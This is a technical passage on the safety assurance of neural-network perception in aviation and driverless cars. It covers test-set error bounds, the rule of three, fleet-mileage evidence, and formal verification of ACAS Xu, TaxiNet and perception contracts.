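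For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues rendered largely the same poses and runways with five image sources and trained a separate network on each. The five training sets had much the same coverage of every parameter in the operational design domain (ODD). Yet the network trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on those from the other four sources. Rendering style affected the result but was not an ODD parameter. A real camera is another image source, and Cappi and colleagues left the comparison between synthetic and real images to future work. The original LARD test set has only 103 real images.

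Developers can look for missing parameters before the system enters service. Ducoffe and colleagues found that runways in their real images tended to lie towards the bottom right, apparently because the cameras were inside the cockpit. Developers could not have predicted this from any pose range. Cappi and colleagues suggest examining which parts of an image led the network to its answer, and adding the causes of false detections to the list of parameters. Recorded flight paths can also supply poses that no engineer thought of. These searches lengthen the list but cannot show that it is complete.

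Monitoring in service samples the real operating conditions. EASA expects applicants to record operational data and watch for changes in the environment. If a condition occurs on one approach in 10,000, a fleet needs about 30,000 approaches for a 95 per cent chance of encountering it at least once, and somebody must then notice that the network was wrong. Relying on monitoring to find such conditions may be acceptable for a runway display in clear weather, but if a system lands the aircraft on its own, the first encounter could cause an accident.

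The remaining option is to narrow the ODD. Excluding night or rain removes conditions that are already on the list, but leaves worn paint and everything else that nobody considered. Restricting the system to named runways is more effective, because the team can photograph each one from many approaches, which captures its surface and surroundings without listing them. This makes the product less useful, and the protection lasts only as long as the runways stay the same. Airports repaint markings and put up new buildings, so the team would have to recheck its runways regularly.

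## From test error to a probability of failure

A coverage argument establishes which conditions the tests include. The safety assessment also needs a probability of failure, because aviation sets its safety targets as rates per flight hour. A team that has photographed every permitted runway and found errors on 1 per cent of its test images still has to work out how often the aircraft will receive wrong guidance.

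EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the concept paper that contains the DAL C limit, sketches a way to do this. For the landing network, the argument has four steps:

1. The team defines an error that corresponds to a hazard, such as a sideways offset wrong by more than 5 m, and measures how often it occurs on the images used to build the network. This is the in-sample error.
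2. It adds an upper bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between the in-sample error and the average error on new images from the same distribution. The sum is a limit on the out-of-sample error.
3. It treats that limit as the probability of a failure mode, such as wrong guidance that looks valid.
4. It calculates how the filter and any other later processing change this probability, and gives the result to the safety assessment.

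EASA warns that the errors are "quantities on average", and it acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research. It also asks the team to study the images with the largest errors and find out where in the ODD they cluster. In its example, EASA considers that a camera landing aid could contribute to hazardous failures, for which the target is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

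How error is defined matters a great deal. Engineers often report a network's average error in metres, but an average of 0.5 m can mean that every estimate is off by 0.5 m, which is harmless, or that one estimate in 40 is off by 20 m and the rest are perfect. Counting only the errors large enough to be dangerous avoids this problem, but the other steps from test error to a probability of failure are harder to defend.

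### How many test images a bound requires

For a network that no longer changes, the mathematician Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 gives a simple bound. Let e be the network's true error rate and ê the rate measured on n independent images. The probability that e exceeds ê by more than g is at most exp(−2ng²). To be 95 per cent confident that the excess is no more than g, the team sets this expression to 0.05 and solves for n:

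n = ln(20) / (2g²)

For a gap of 0.1 percentage points, g is 0.001 and n is about 1.5 million images. Pai uses the two-sided version, which also limits how far the measured rate can lie above the true one and requires 1.84 million images.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true error rate, including 50 per cent, where chance variation is largest. A team whose network is wrong on about 1 per cent of images needs far fewer images than the inequality requires, about 27,000 for the same gap and confidence by the usual normal approximation. If the network makes no errors on 3,000 independent images, that is enough to put its true error rate below 0.1 per cent.

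These figures assume that the team chose the network before looking at the test results. If it instead keeps the best of 20 networks, it can correct for the selection by dividing the permitted 5 per cent chance of a misleading result among the 20. This replaces ln(20) with ln(400) and doubles the number of images to 3 million. The increase is manageable, but a team can calculate it only if it records how many networks it tested.

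A more serious difficulty is that the images may not be independent. A camera taking ten images a second collects 1.5 million in 42 hours, but if each approach lasts a minute, those images come from only 2,500 approaches. In the worst case, the network is either right on every image of an approach or wrong on every one. The team then has only 2,500 independent results, and the same formula gives a gap of 2.4 percentage points instead of 0.1.

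The test images must also come from the same distribution as the images the aircraft will encounter in service. Cima and colleagues say that any guarantee on unseen data requires checking this during operation. A larger test set does not correct a mismatch between the two distributions, and neither does conformal prediction, which uses past errors to put an interval around each new estimate.

### Why bounds based on complexity are looser

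A team would prefer to derive the bound from its training images, since it already has them. Because training selected the network for its performance on those images, such a bound is valid only if it holds simultaneously for every network that training could have selected.

A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, is one of 2 to the power of 32 million possible networks. Dividing the 5 per cent among all of them, as with the 20 candidates, means that a gap of 0.1 percentage points now requires about 11 trillion images.

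Statistical learning theory has a more refined measure of how many different functions a family of models can represent, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. It is the largest number of inputs to which the family can assign yes-or-no labels in every possible combination. EASA quotes a bound on the gap in terms of this dimension d, the number of training examples N and the permitted probability δ that the bound fails:

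gap < √[(d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

With d and N both equal to one million, the bound on the gap is 83 percentage points, which is useless. With 100 million images, it is still 23 percentage points. EASA concludes that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the team has an unreasonable amount of data.

Networks usually generalise much better than this. The bound is pessimistic because it depends only on the family of networks and has to hold for any data, including data with nothing to learn. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on randomly assigned labels and found that the networks could memorise the labels almost perfectly. A network that has memorised random labels has no training errors but does no better than chance on new images, so a bound that covers it cannot be tight. Researchers have obtained smaller bounds by compressing networks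 after training, which reduces the number of possible functions. For now, EASA points applicants to bounds from a separate test set, which requires them to collect a large enough one.

### Error per frame and failure per approach

Even an exact error rate per image would not give the probability of a failed approach, just as the stop-sign detector's rate per frame did not limit how many signs the car would miss. The table compares three ways the same errors could be distributed for a network that is wrong on 1 per cent of images, on approaches of 600 images each.

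| Pattern of errors | Approaches with any wrong image | Approaches with six seconds of wrong images in a row | Approaches wrong throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each image independent | 99.8% | Practically none | Practically none |
| Separate blocks of 60 images, each all right or all wrong | 9.6% | 9.6% | Practically none |
| Whole approach all right or all wrong | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the first case, almost every approach contains about six scattered errors, which the filter can reject or smooth. In the last case, 99 approaches have no errors and one is wrong throughout, possibly with a steady error that the innovation test cannot detect.

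The third step of EASA's argument therefore needs information about how errors follow one another. In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021), Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues measured how long the errors of Daedalean's landing network remain correlated and compared its raw outputs with filtered ones. Such measurements can support a claim about typical approaches, but rare approaches in which the network's estimates are wrong throughout may not appear in the data. The project's flight tests consisted of 18 approaches. Even if all 18 had been faultless, the failure probability per approach could have been as high as 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

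Averages over approaches can hide concentrated errors in the same way. If the network always fails at one airport in a hundred, the fleet's average failure rate may be 1 per cent, but a crew based at that airport will get wrong guidance every day.

Some researchers connect accuracy to hazards without calculating a single probability. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) study a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft onto the centreline after touchdown. They use the network's accuracy, robustness and data as premises in a structured argument that the system does what its users need, meets its requirements and has no unacceptable side effects. This makes the assumptions visible, but an assessor still has to decide what level of accuracy is sufficient.

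### From a safety target to an error rate

Pai works backwards from the safety target. In his example, the network that looks for no-entry signs during taxiing is allowed at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per taxi operation. Given the aircraft's speed, its braking and the pilot's reaction time, the network has 12 images in which to find a sign. The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so a failure requires at least seven misses.

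If each image is an independent trial with miss probability p, the probability of failure is the sum of C(12, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ for k from 7 to 12, where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. This probability equals the budget when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds this value of p down and requires the network to miss the sign in at most 10 per cent of images. At a 10 per cent miss rate, the calculated probability that the system misses the sign is 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 20,000.

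This calculation depends on errors being independent across the 12 images, which show the same sign from slightly different distances. Suppose the network misses 1 per cent of signs in all 12 images, perhaps because those signs are dirty, and misses the other signs in 9.1 per cent of images, independently. Its overall miss rate is still 10 per cent, so it meets the requirement. But it fails to confirm about 1 per cent of signs, which is 50 times the budget.

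Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent, but says the model only sets the requirements, which the team must verify on realistic sequences of images. He also argues that a network that meets the requirements will meet the safety target by construction. The network with the dirty signs shows that this holds only if the requirements limit the failure rate for whole sequences as well as for single images. Pai does list the requirement for sequences separately.

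The team should therefore test the confirmed result directly. This takes about 15,000 independent encounters with signs if no failures occur, which is feasible for a taxiing aid whose failure is minor. The per-image calculation is still useful early in a project for deciding whether to keep developing a network. Pai's example does not cover false detections, so the full requirements would be stricter.

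### Separate estimates for separate situations

An overall error rate also hides differences between operating conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes dividing the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and estimating the failure probability in each. The method starts from a neutral prior equivalent to one success and one failure, then adds the successes and failures observed in each situation. The uncertainty of the estimate is 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of observations. If the system assigns an 80 per cent probability to rain, 80 per cent of the observation counts towards rain and 20 per cent towards dry weather.

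They applied the method to a standard object detector on 10,000 images from American roads. The results for people were:

| Situation | People in the images | Found | Estimated detection probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

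The combined estimate is precise but gives almost no information about detection in fog, because fewer than one observation in a thousand was made in fog. The method weights each situation by how often it occurs, so a manufacturer can change the weights for a new market without repeating the tests. If a fifth of the people were encountered in fog at dawn or dusk, and the rest in the original mix of conditions, the detection probability would fall from 0.65 to about 0.57.

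Herd and colleagues use fog as an example of a situation that needs more testing because the uncertainty is high, but the result already gives a manufacturer reason to exclude fog if the 22 observations are independent. A detection probability of 0.65 would then be very unlikely to produce only five successes. However, several of the 22 people may appear in the same photograph, and the method treats them as separate trials. Herd and colleagues list this clustering as a limitation, along with the rapid growth in the number of situations as conditions are added.

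The landing team could use the method for haze, low sun and wet runways, but would need data for each situation. A bound of 0.1 per cent in each of eight situations requires 3,000 error-free independent trials per situation, regardless of how common each one is.

### The rule of three

Testing the complete system avoids the step from images to approaches. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in t hours is exp(−λt). That probability falls to 5 per cent when λt is about 3. After t hours without failure, a tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/t, a result known as the rule of three. The table applies this rule to the aviation targets. The last column assumes 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

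| Severity of the failure | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 days |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

One failure during the test increases the required amount of testing by more than half. Correcting the fault also changes the system, so strictly the testing has to start again. Butler and Finelli, whose 1993 calculation gave even longer test times, also rejected redundancy as a solution, because multiplying the failure rates of separate channels is valid only if the channels fail independently.

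In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, published the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini approached the question through an assessor's beliefs. In their analysis, an assessor who begins with no strong opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without failure should give the system a probability of t/(t + s) of surviving another s hours. After a thousand hours without failure, the system therefore has an even chance of surviving the next thousand, but only about one chance in a thousand of surviving the next million. To give it an even chance of surviving a million hours after a thousand-hour test, the assessor must have been nearly that confident before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini examined other sources of such confidence, including experience with similar systems and formal proof, and found none strong enough to justify the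 highest claims.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same statistics to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

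### Prior evidence and simulation

The rule of three does not use anything an assessor knows before testing starts. Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London developed from about 2011, uses some of that knowledge. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify. In the conservative version, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the method finds the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with them.

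For example, an assessor may have confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than ε, and want to claim that it is below a larger value p. In the least favourable case, the rate is either exactly ε, with probability θ, or only just above p. After t hours without failure, the confidence that the rate meets the claim is at least

θe^(−εt) / [θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−pt)]

Suppose p is the major target of 10⁻⁵ per hour and ε is a tenth of that. An assessor who starts 90 per cent confident reaches 95 per cent after 83,000 hours, a little over a quarter of what the rule of three requires. One who starts 50 per cent confident needs 327,000 hours, slightly more than the rule of three requires. For the catastrophic target of 10⁻⁹, an assessor who starts 90 per cent confident still needs 830 million hours.

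The method therefore makes moderate claims easier to support, provided the initial confidence has a good basis. For conventional aviation software, the service record provides that basis, but learned estimators lack such a record. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident in a network because its team followed the W-shaped process is assuming much of what the tests should establish.

Simulation can provide more test hours and concentrate them on dangerous situations. If low sun on a wet runway occurs on one approach in 10,000 and the network fails on 1 per cent of those, the condition causes one failure per million approaches. Random testing would need about three million approaches to produce three such failures. A simulator that generates only this condition would need about 300, and the team can divide the measured failure rate by 10,000 to get the condition's contribution to the overall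 rate. In 2023 Shuo Feng and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a refined version of this method made the testing of driverless cars 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The saving applies only to dangers that the team, or its search algorithm, can find. To show that the other 9,999 approaches in 10,000 do not also contribute one failure per million, the team still needs about three million ordinary runs. That many may be feasible in simulation, but the simulator has to reproduce whatever makes the network fail, and the effect of rendering style in the LARD 2.0 experiments is a reason for caution about this. Three million simulated approaches would give a precise failure rate in the simulator, but the team would need real flights to find out how far that rate applies to the aircraft.

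### What fleet data can bound

Driverless cars have now covered distances that seemed remote when Kalra and Paddock wrote in 2016. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. It calculated that its cars had about 80 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers in the same areas, and about 90 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. An earlier comparison by Waymo researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, shows that estimates become less precise as the harm becomes rarer. The estimated reduction in crashes with a suspected serious injury was 85 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 39 to 99 per cent.

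These distances are enough to compare injury rates, and they support the conclusion that serious injuries are substantially reduced, but they are not enough to compare death rates. Even with no deaths, 127 million miles would only show that the rate is below 2.4 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Showing that the rate is below the human one would take 275 million miles without a death. The fleet added about 31 million miles in the third quarter of 2025, and at that pace it would pass 275 million around the end of 2026. But in January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. If the count includes one death, regardless of who caused it, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

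The evidence is even weaker by aviation's standards. At an average of 25 mph, 127 million miles take about five million hours. An event that never happened in that time has a rate below 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which meets the target for major failures but not for hazardous ones. The total also combines many versions of the software, so it bounds the current version's rate only if the updates did not increase that rate.

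An airline could collect similar evidence without risking a landing by running the network in shadow mode. It would record the network's estimates while the pilots land with the usual instruments, then compare them with the aircraft's surveyed track. A thousand aircraft making four landings a day would record 1.46 million approaches a year. If none contained a dangerous error, the failure probability would be below about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per approach, or 10⁻⁶ per hour for two-hour flights. That bound would be ten times the target for a hazardous failure, but well within the target for a major one. However, the pilots keep the aircraft near the centreline whatever the network estimates, so the recordings may not include the positions the aircraft would reach if the network's errors were steering it.

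## Formal proof about a network, alone and inside the loop

A formal proof covers every input in a stated set, including those that tests and recordings missed. Programs called verifiers have proved properties of prototype neural networks for aircraft since 2017. A network that processes landing-camera images is harder to verify, because nobody can define the set of all runway images, and because a proof about the network's output does not by itself show where the aircraft will go.

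### What a verifier proves

A verifier takes a trained network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. If the statement is false, the verifier may find a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y, which anyone can confirm by running the network. Often the verifier runs out of time before doing either.

The simplest method is interval propagation. Consider a tiny network that converts a signed sideways offset x into a distance y from the centreline, using two hidden neurons:

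h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

The function max(0, ·) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Here y always equals the absolute value of x. If x lies between −10 and 10 m, y is at most 10 m, so a requirement that y never exceed 12 m would hold.

Interval propagation computes the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 10, so y lies between 0 and 20. This bound is correct, but it is twice the true maximum and does not prove the requirement. It is loose because the method adds the largest h₁, which occurs at x = 10, to the largest h₂, which occurs at x = −10, although no single input produces both.

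Splitting the range at zero solves the problem. For negative x, h₁ is zero and y is at most 10, and for positive x, h₂ is zero and y is again at most 10. In the worst case, however, a verifier has to check every combination of the neurons' two states, and 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Bounding each neuron by a straight line in x takes less computation. On this range, h₁ is at most (10 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (10 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and shows that y is at most 10, which is exact. The bounds are rarely this tight in a large network, so modern verifiers combine them with splitting.

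*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper's verifier was fast enough for some useful cases.

### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it chooses between "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The choice depends on the other aircraft's position and heading, both speeds, the time until the two are at the same height, and the previous advisory. The designers stored the best choice for each combination in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified avionics. Researchers therefore trained 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, to approximate the table in less than 3 MB total. Each network scores every advisory, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

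Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out errors between the simulated cases. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets a neuron temporarily violate the max(0, ·) rule and then repairs it, splitting the neuron into two cases only after repeated repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons often settled all the others. Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

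| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For a distant and much slower intruder, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| For an intruder close ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
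| With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| With large vertical separation and a previous weak left turn, the advisory is "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Counterexample |

The first row took about 110 hours of computing. The 35 counterexamples in the second row were acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so the error was in the property. The counterexample in the last row was a real disagreement with the original table. Simulations had also shown it, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining.

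The proved properties can cover very little of the input space. One property, about an approaching intruder, applies only at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 ft, within about 3.4° of straight ahead, with the intruder flying almost directly towards the aircraft and both aircraft near their top speeds. Multiplying the fractions it covers of the five input ranges gives about one part in 40 million of the space. Even 42 successful proofs leave nearly all of that space unexamined, although encounters are not spread evenly over it and a head-on encounter matters more than most.

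### What verifiers are used on now

EASA has considered whether such proofs could count towards learning assurance. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, published in April 2023, studied a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft. It concluded that, for a set of key objectives in EASA's concept paper, formal methods can assess a network's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. It did not recommend a particular method or tool. Cofer (2023), presenting the project for Collins, described formal methods as a proposed "anticipated means of compliance" with those objectives.

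Collins also gave three such networks to VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, their inputs are sensor readings over a period of time, and the properties are of three kinds:

- Robustness: the estimate stays within limits when between 2 and 16 readings change by 5 to 40 per cent.
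- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the right direction when readings shift by 5 to 20 per cent. For example, signs of greater wear should not lengthen the estimated life.
- If-then rules: when the readings lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

Engineers can write such rules because each reading has a physical meaning, but they have no comparable rule for the brightness of one pixel in a runway image. Even for bearings, the first two kinds of property apply only around points drawn from the test data.

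The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. Second place went to a verifier that its developers produced in two months with an AI coding tool. The problems differed greatly in size:

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Rules for advisories |
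| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Same answer when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
| Bearing life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | The three kinds above |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Same answer under small pixel changes |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same answer when between one and all of the pixels change |

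The table lists the problems that the organisers set, so it may include large networks that no tool verified. The transformers' developers deliberately kept them to two or three layers, and they classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Two of the tools can also use a sampling method that works better on large networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

Proofs about image networks usually show that small pixel changes do not alter the output. They do not show that the output is correct, and a network that always mistakes a certain taxiway for the runway can still pass. The changes they cover also differ from those a camera encounters. A skid mark, for example, changes a few pixels by far more than a limit of 1/255 per pixel allows.

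Rounding also complicates verification because many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, while the network runs in finite precision. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that satisfied the stated conditions only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the judges could count both as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to meet its limits exactly, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on numerical details. An applicant would therefore need a margin between the proved bound and the requirement, like the one Valot and colleagues calculate between a trained model and its deployed version.

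### Collisions that the network properties did not exclude

All of these properties concern a single output of the network, but the loop is safe only if the aircraft, starting from any permitted state, never reaches an unsafe one. Proving this requires a model of how the aircraft responds to each command. ACAS Xu could always command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and still cause a collision, because it chooses an advisory every second and a later one can undo an earlier one.

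Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the loop was safe under favourable assumptions. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. A collision means the aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally at the same height.

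The method works backwards from collisions. It divides all collision states into about 1.27 million small sets. For each set, it calculates where the aircraft would have been one second earlier under each advisory, and runs the networks to check whether they would have given that advisory there. It keeps only the states where they would have given it, and repeats the step from those. If no states remain, no path leads to that collision. If it reaches a state beyond the system's range of 60,760 ft, the method has found a path from a permitted start to a collision. Bak and Tran round the inputs to a grid, initially of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5°, to keep the number of network runs finite.

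The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks, without rounding, also produced collisions from the same starting states. In one case, a fast intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving clear of its path. The system commands a turn back into that path, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened. In another case, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180° to 180°. The intruder's direction has barely changed, but the network's input has jumped from one end of its range to the other.

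Random simulation finds some of these collisions but misses the more extreme ones. For aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 collisions on average. For aircraft that started at different heights, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. In the simulated collisions, the protected aircraft never flew faster than 452 ft/s, while the backward search found a collision at 964 ft/s.

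Bak and Tran proved safety when the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The lower limit is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise, so the proof covers little of what an unmanned aircraft does. It applies only to the version with rounded inputs, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 ft/s can cross the whole collision zone between checks, though known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

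Developers could make the rounding part of the design. A network with rounded inputs behaves like a large table with no inputs between its entries, so developers can check every entry. This method works for any type or size of network, but it slightly worsens performance and is only practical if the number of inputs is small. A camera image with a few million pixels has far too many possible values to check.

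### Replacing the camera with a generator

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) points out that there is no established way to mathematically model the range of real images a system might encounter. One workaround is to train a second network to produce the images.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verified the taxiing network TaxiNet, whose task was to keep an aircraft near the centre of a runway. The images come from a simulated camera on the right wing of a small Cessna in the flight simulator X-Plane, and are reduced to 8 × 16 grey pixels. From each image, the network estimates the sideways offset p in metres and the heading error θ in degrees, and a rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The aircraft moves at 5 m/s.

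The verification had four steps:

1. The team trained a generator on 10,000 images from a 200 m stretch of one runway. Its inputs are p, θ and two further numbers that account for other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view.
2. They connected the generator's output to TaxiNet's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, and verifiers can handle it.
3. They divided the possible offsets and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over every position in the cell and every permitted value of the two extra numbers.
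4. From these bounds and the equations of motion, they calculated which cells the aircraft could enter next, and repeated the calculation.

The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any offset within its edges, provided the heading error is reasonably small. If the heading error is below 10°, the aircraft also reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds from any offset on the runway, and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards, which probably have no time to turn.

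The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so its value depends on how accurate those images are. To check this, Katz, Corso and colleagues calculated how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could make. For the generator they used, even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway edge. Another generator they trained left out large parts of the centreline dashes, so a proof based on it, though just as rigorous, would have covered images that do not match the runway.

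The comparison with training images cannot reveal conditions missing from them, such as rain, dusk or another airport. The team also chose to restrict the set of images. It narrowed the ranges of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced odd-looking images near the limits. This removed 36 per cent of the combinations but, by the team's measure, hardly affected the match with the training images. The decision was sensible, but an assessor would have to accept it on the same kind of evidence as any other argument about data coverage.

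Later work tightened the analysis. When a method bounds each time step separately, it combines worst cases that cannot occur together, as interval propagation does with h₁ and h₂. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) treats successive steps as one larger network. In one taxiing test with cells twice as large in each direction, the older method could not prove safety at three seconds, but analyzing two steps together could.

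Applying the approach to landing would require much larger images. A taxiing aircraft is close to the markings, so an image of 128 pixels is enough to steer by. From 3,000 m away, the example runway is only 15 pixels wide in the full image. If the full image is 2,000 pixels wide, shrinking it to a width of 16 pixels would leave the runway about a tenth of a pixel wide.

### Perception contracts

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, describe the image processing of a prototype landing system as well beyond the reach of network verifiers. They therefore prove the safety of the loop without analysing the network. A perception contract assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of estimates that the system may produce there. For example, it might allow a sideways error of 3 m far from the runway and 0.5 m close to it. A valid contract meets two conditions:

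- Conformance: in every state and environment considered, the actual estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the aircraft meets its safety requirement as long as every estimate lies in M(x), however unfavourable the estimates are within that set.

If both hold, the aircraft is safe. The proof of correctness uses only the contract, the controller and the flight dynamics, and engineers can test the network separately against the contract. The contract also gives the network a specification derived from the aircraft's requirements, which it would otherwise lack.

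The team applied the method to a simulated approach that starts 2.3 km from touchdown. They learned the contract from 40,000 samples, aiming for at least 90 per cent of estimates to conform. Whenever the proof failed, their algorithm split the starting positions into smaller sets and removed the lighting conditions with the largest errors. After 12 rounds, the proof succeeded with a contract to which 92.4 per cent of the samples conformed. The excluded conditions included a low sun in otherwise normal light, where glare on the runway hid the points the network has to detect. The aircraft met the requirement in all 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions, but failed in eight out of ten under the excluded ones.

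The proof assumes that every estimate conforms, but the measured conformance was only 92.4 per cent. In the 30 successful landings, 410 of 30,000 estimates violated the contract, an average of about 14 per landing, and the proof does not cover a landing with even one violation. The aircraft evidently tolerated these violations, but the evidence is 30 simulations, which on their own are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10 per cent. A larger M(x) would contain more of the estimates, but the aircraft might then no longer be provably safe. As Li and colleagues note, the measured conformance also depends on the samples being representative.

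### Bounding the error near the training data

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, derive an error bound from an assumption about how quickly perception gets worse away from the training data. Their theorem limits how far estimation errors can carry a vehicle into positions where those errors grow. Let E be the largest perception error during a run and D the largest distance from the training positions. Then:

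E ≤ E₀ + S·D

D ≤ D₀ + G·E

E₀ is the largest error at the training positions themselves. S is the assumed limit on how much the error grows per metre of distance from them. D₀ is how far the vehicle would stray with perfect perception, and G is how strongly the controller turns perception errors into movement. Substituting the first line into the second gives

D ≤ (D₀ + G·E₀) / (1 − S·G)

provided that S·G is less than 1. The limit S has to hold out to at least this distance.

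Suppose the perception error is at most 0.5 m at the training positions and grows by 0.2 m for each metre away from them. Suppose also that the aircraft would stray 1 m with perfect perception and that G is 2. Then D is at most 3.3 m and the perception error is at most 1.2 m. If the error instead grows by 0.5 m per metre, S·G equals 1 and there is no bound, because each error may move the aircraft far enough to cause another just as large.

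Engineers can therefore make the loop safer without changing the network by designing a controller with a smaller G, although it will follow its intended path less closely. In a driving simulator, Dean and colleagues compared such controllers with standard ones, including the LQG design, which Doyle had shown has no guaranteed margins. The standard controllers drifted away from the training data until perception failed, while the robust ones stayed close. For a certain class of systems, the limit on G is also no stricter than necessary, because if G exceeds it, some error pattern with the assumed S makes the loop unstable.

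The guarantee depends on S, which tests alone cannot establish. Dean and colleagues estimate S by sampling densely around each training position and taking the steepest change in error they observe. A steeper change could lie between the samples, so they add a margin, but calculating that margin requires a further assumption about smoothness. If the state has six dimensions, halving the distance between samples takes 64 times as many samples. Statistical error bounds are not enough, because they limit how often errors occur or how large they are on average, while the theorem requires a bound on the largest possible error.

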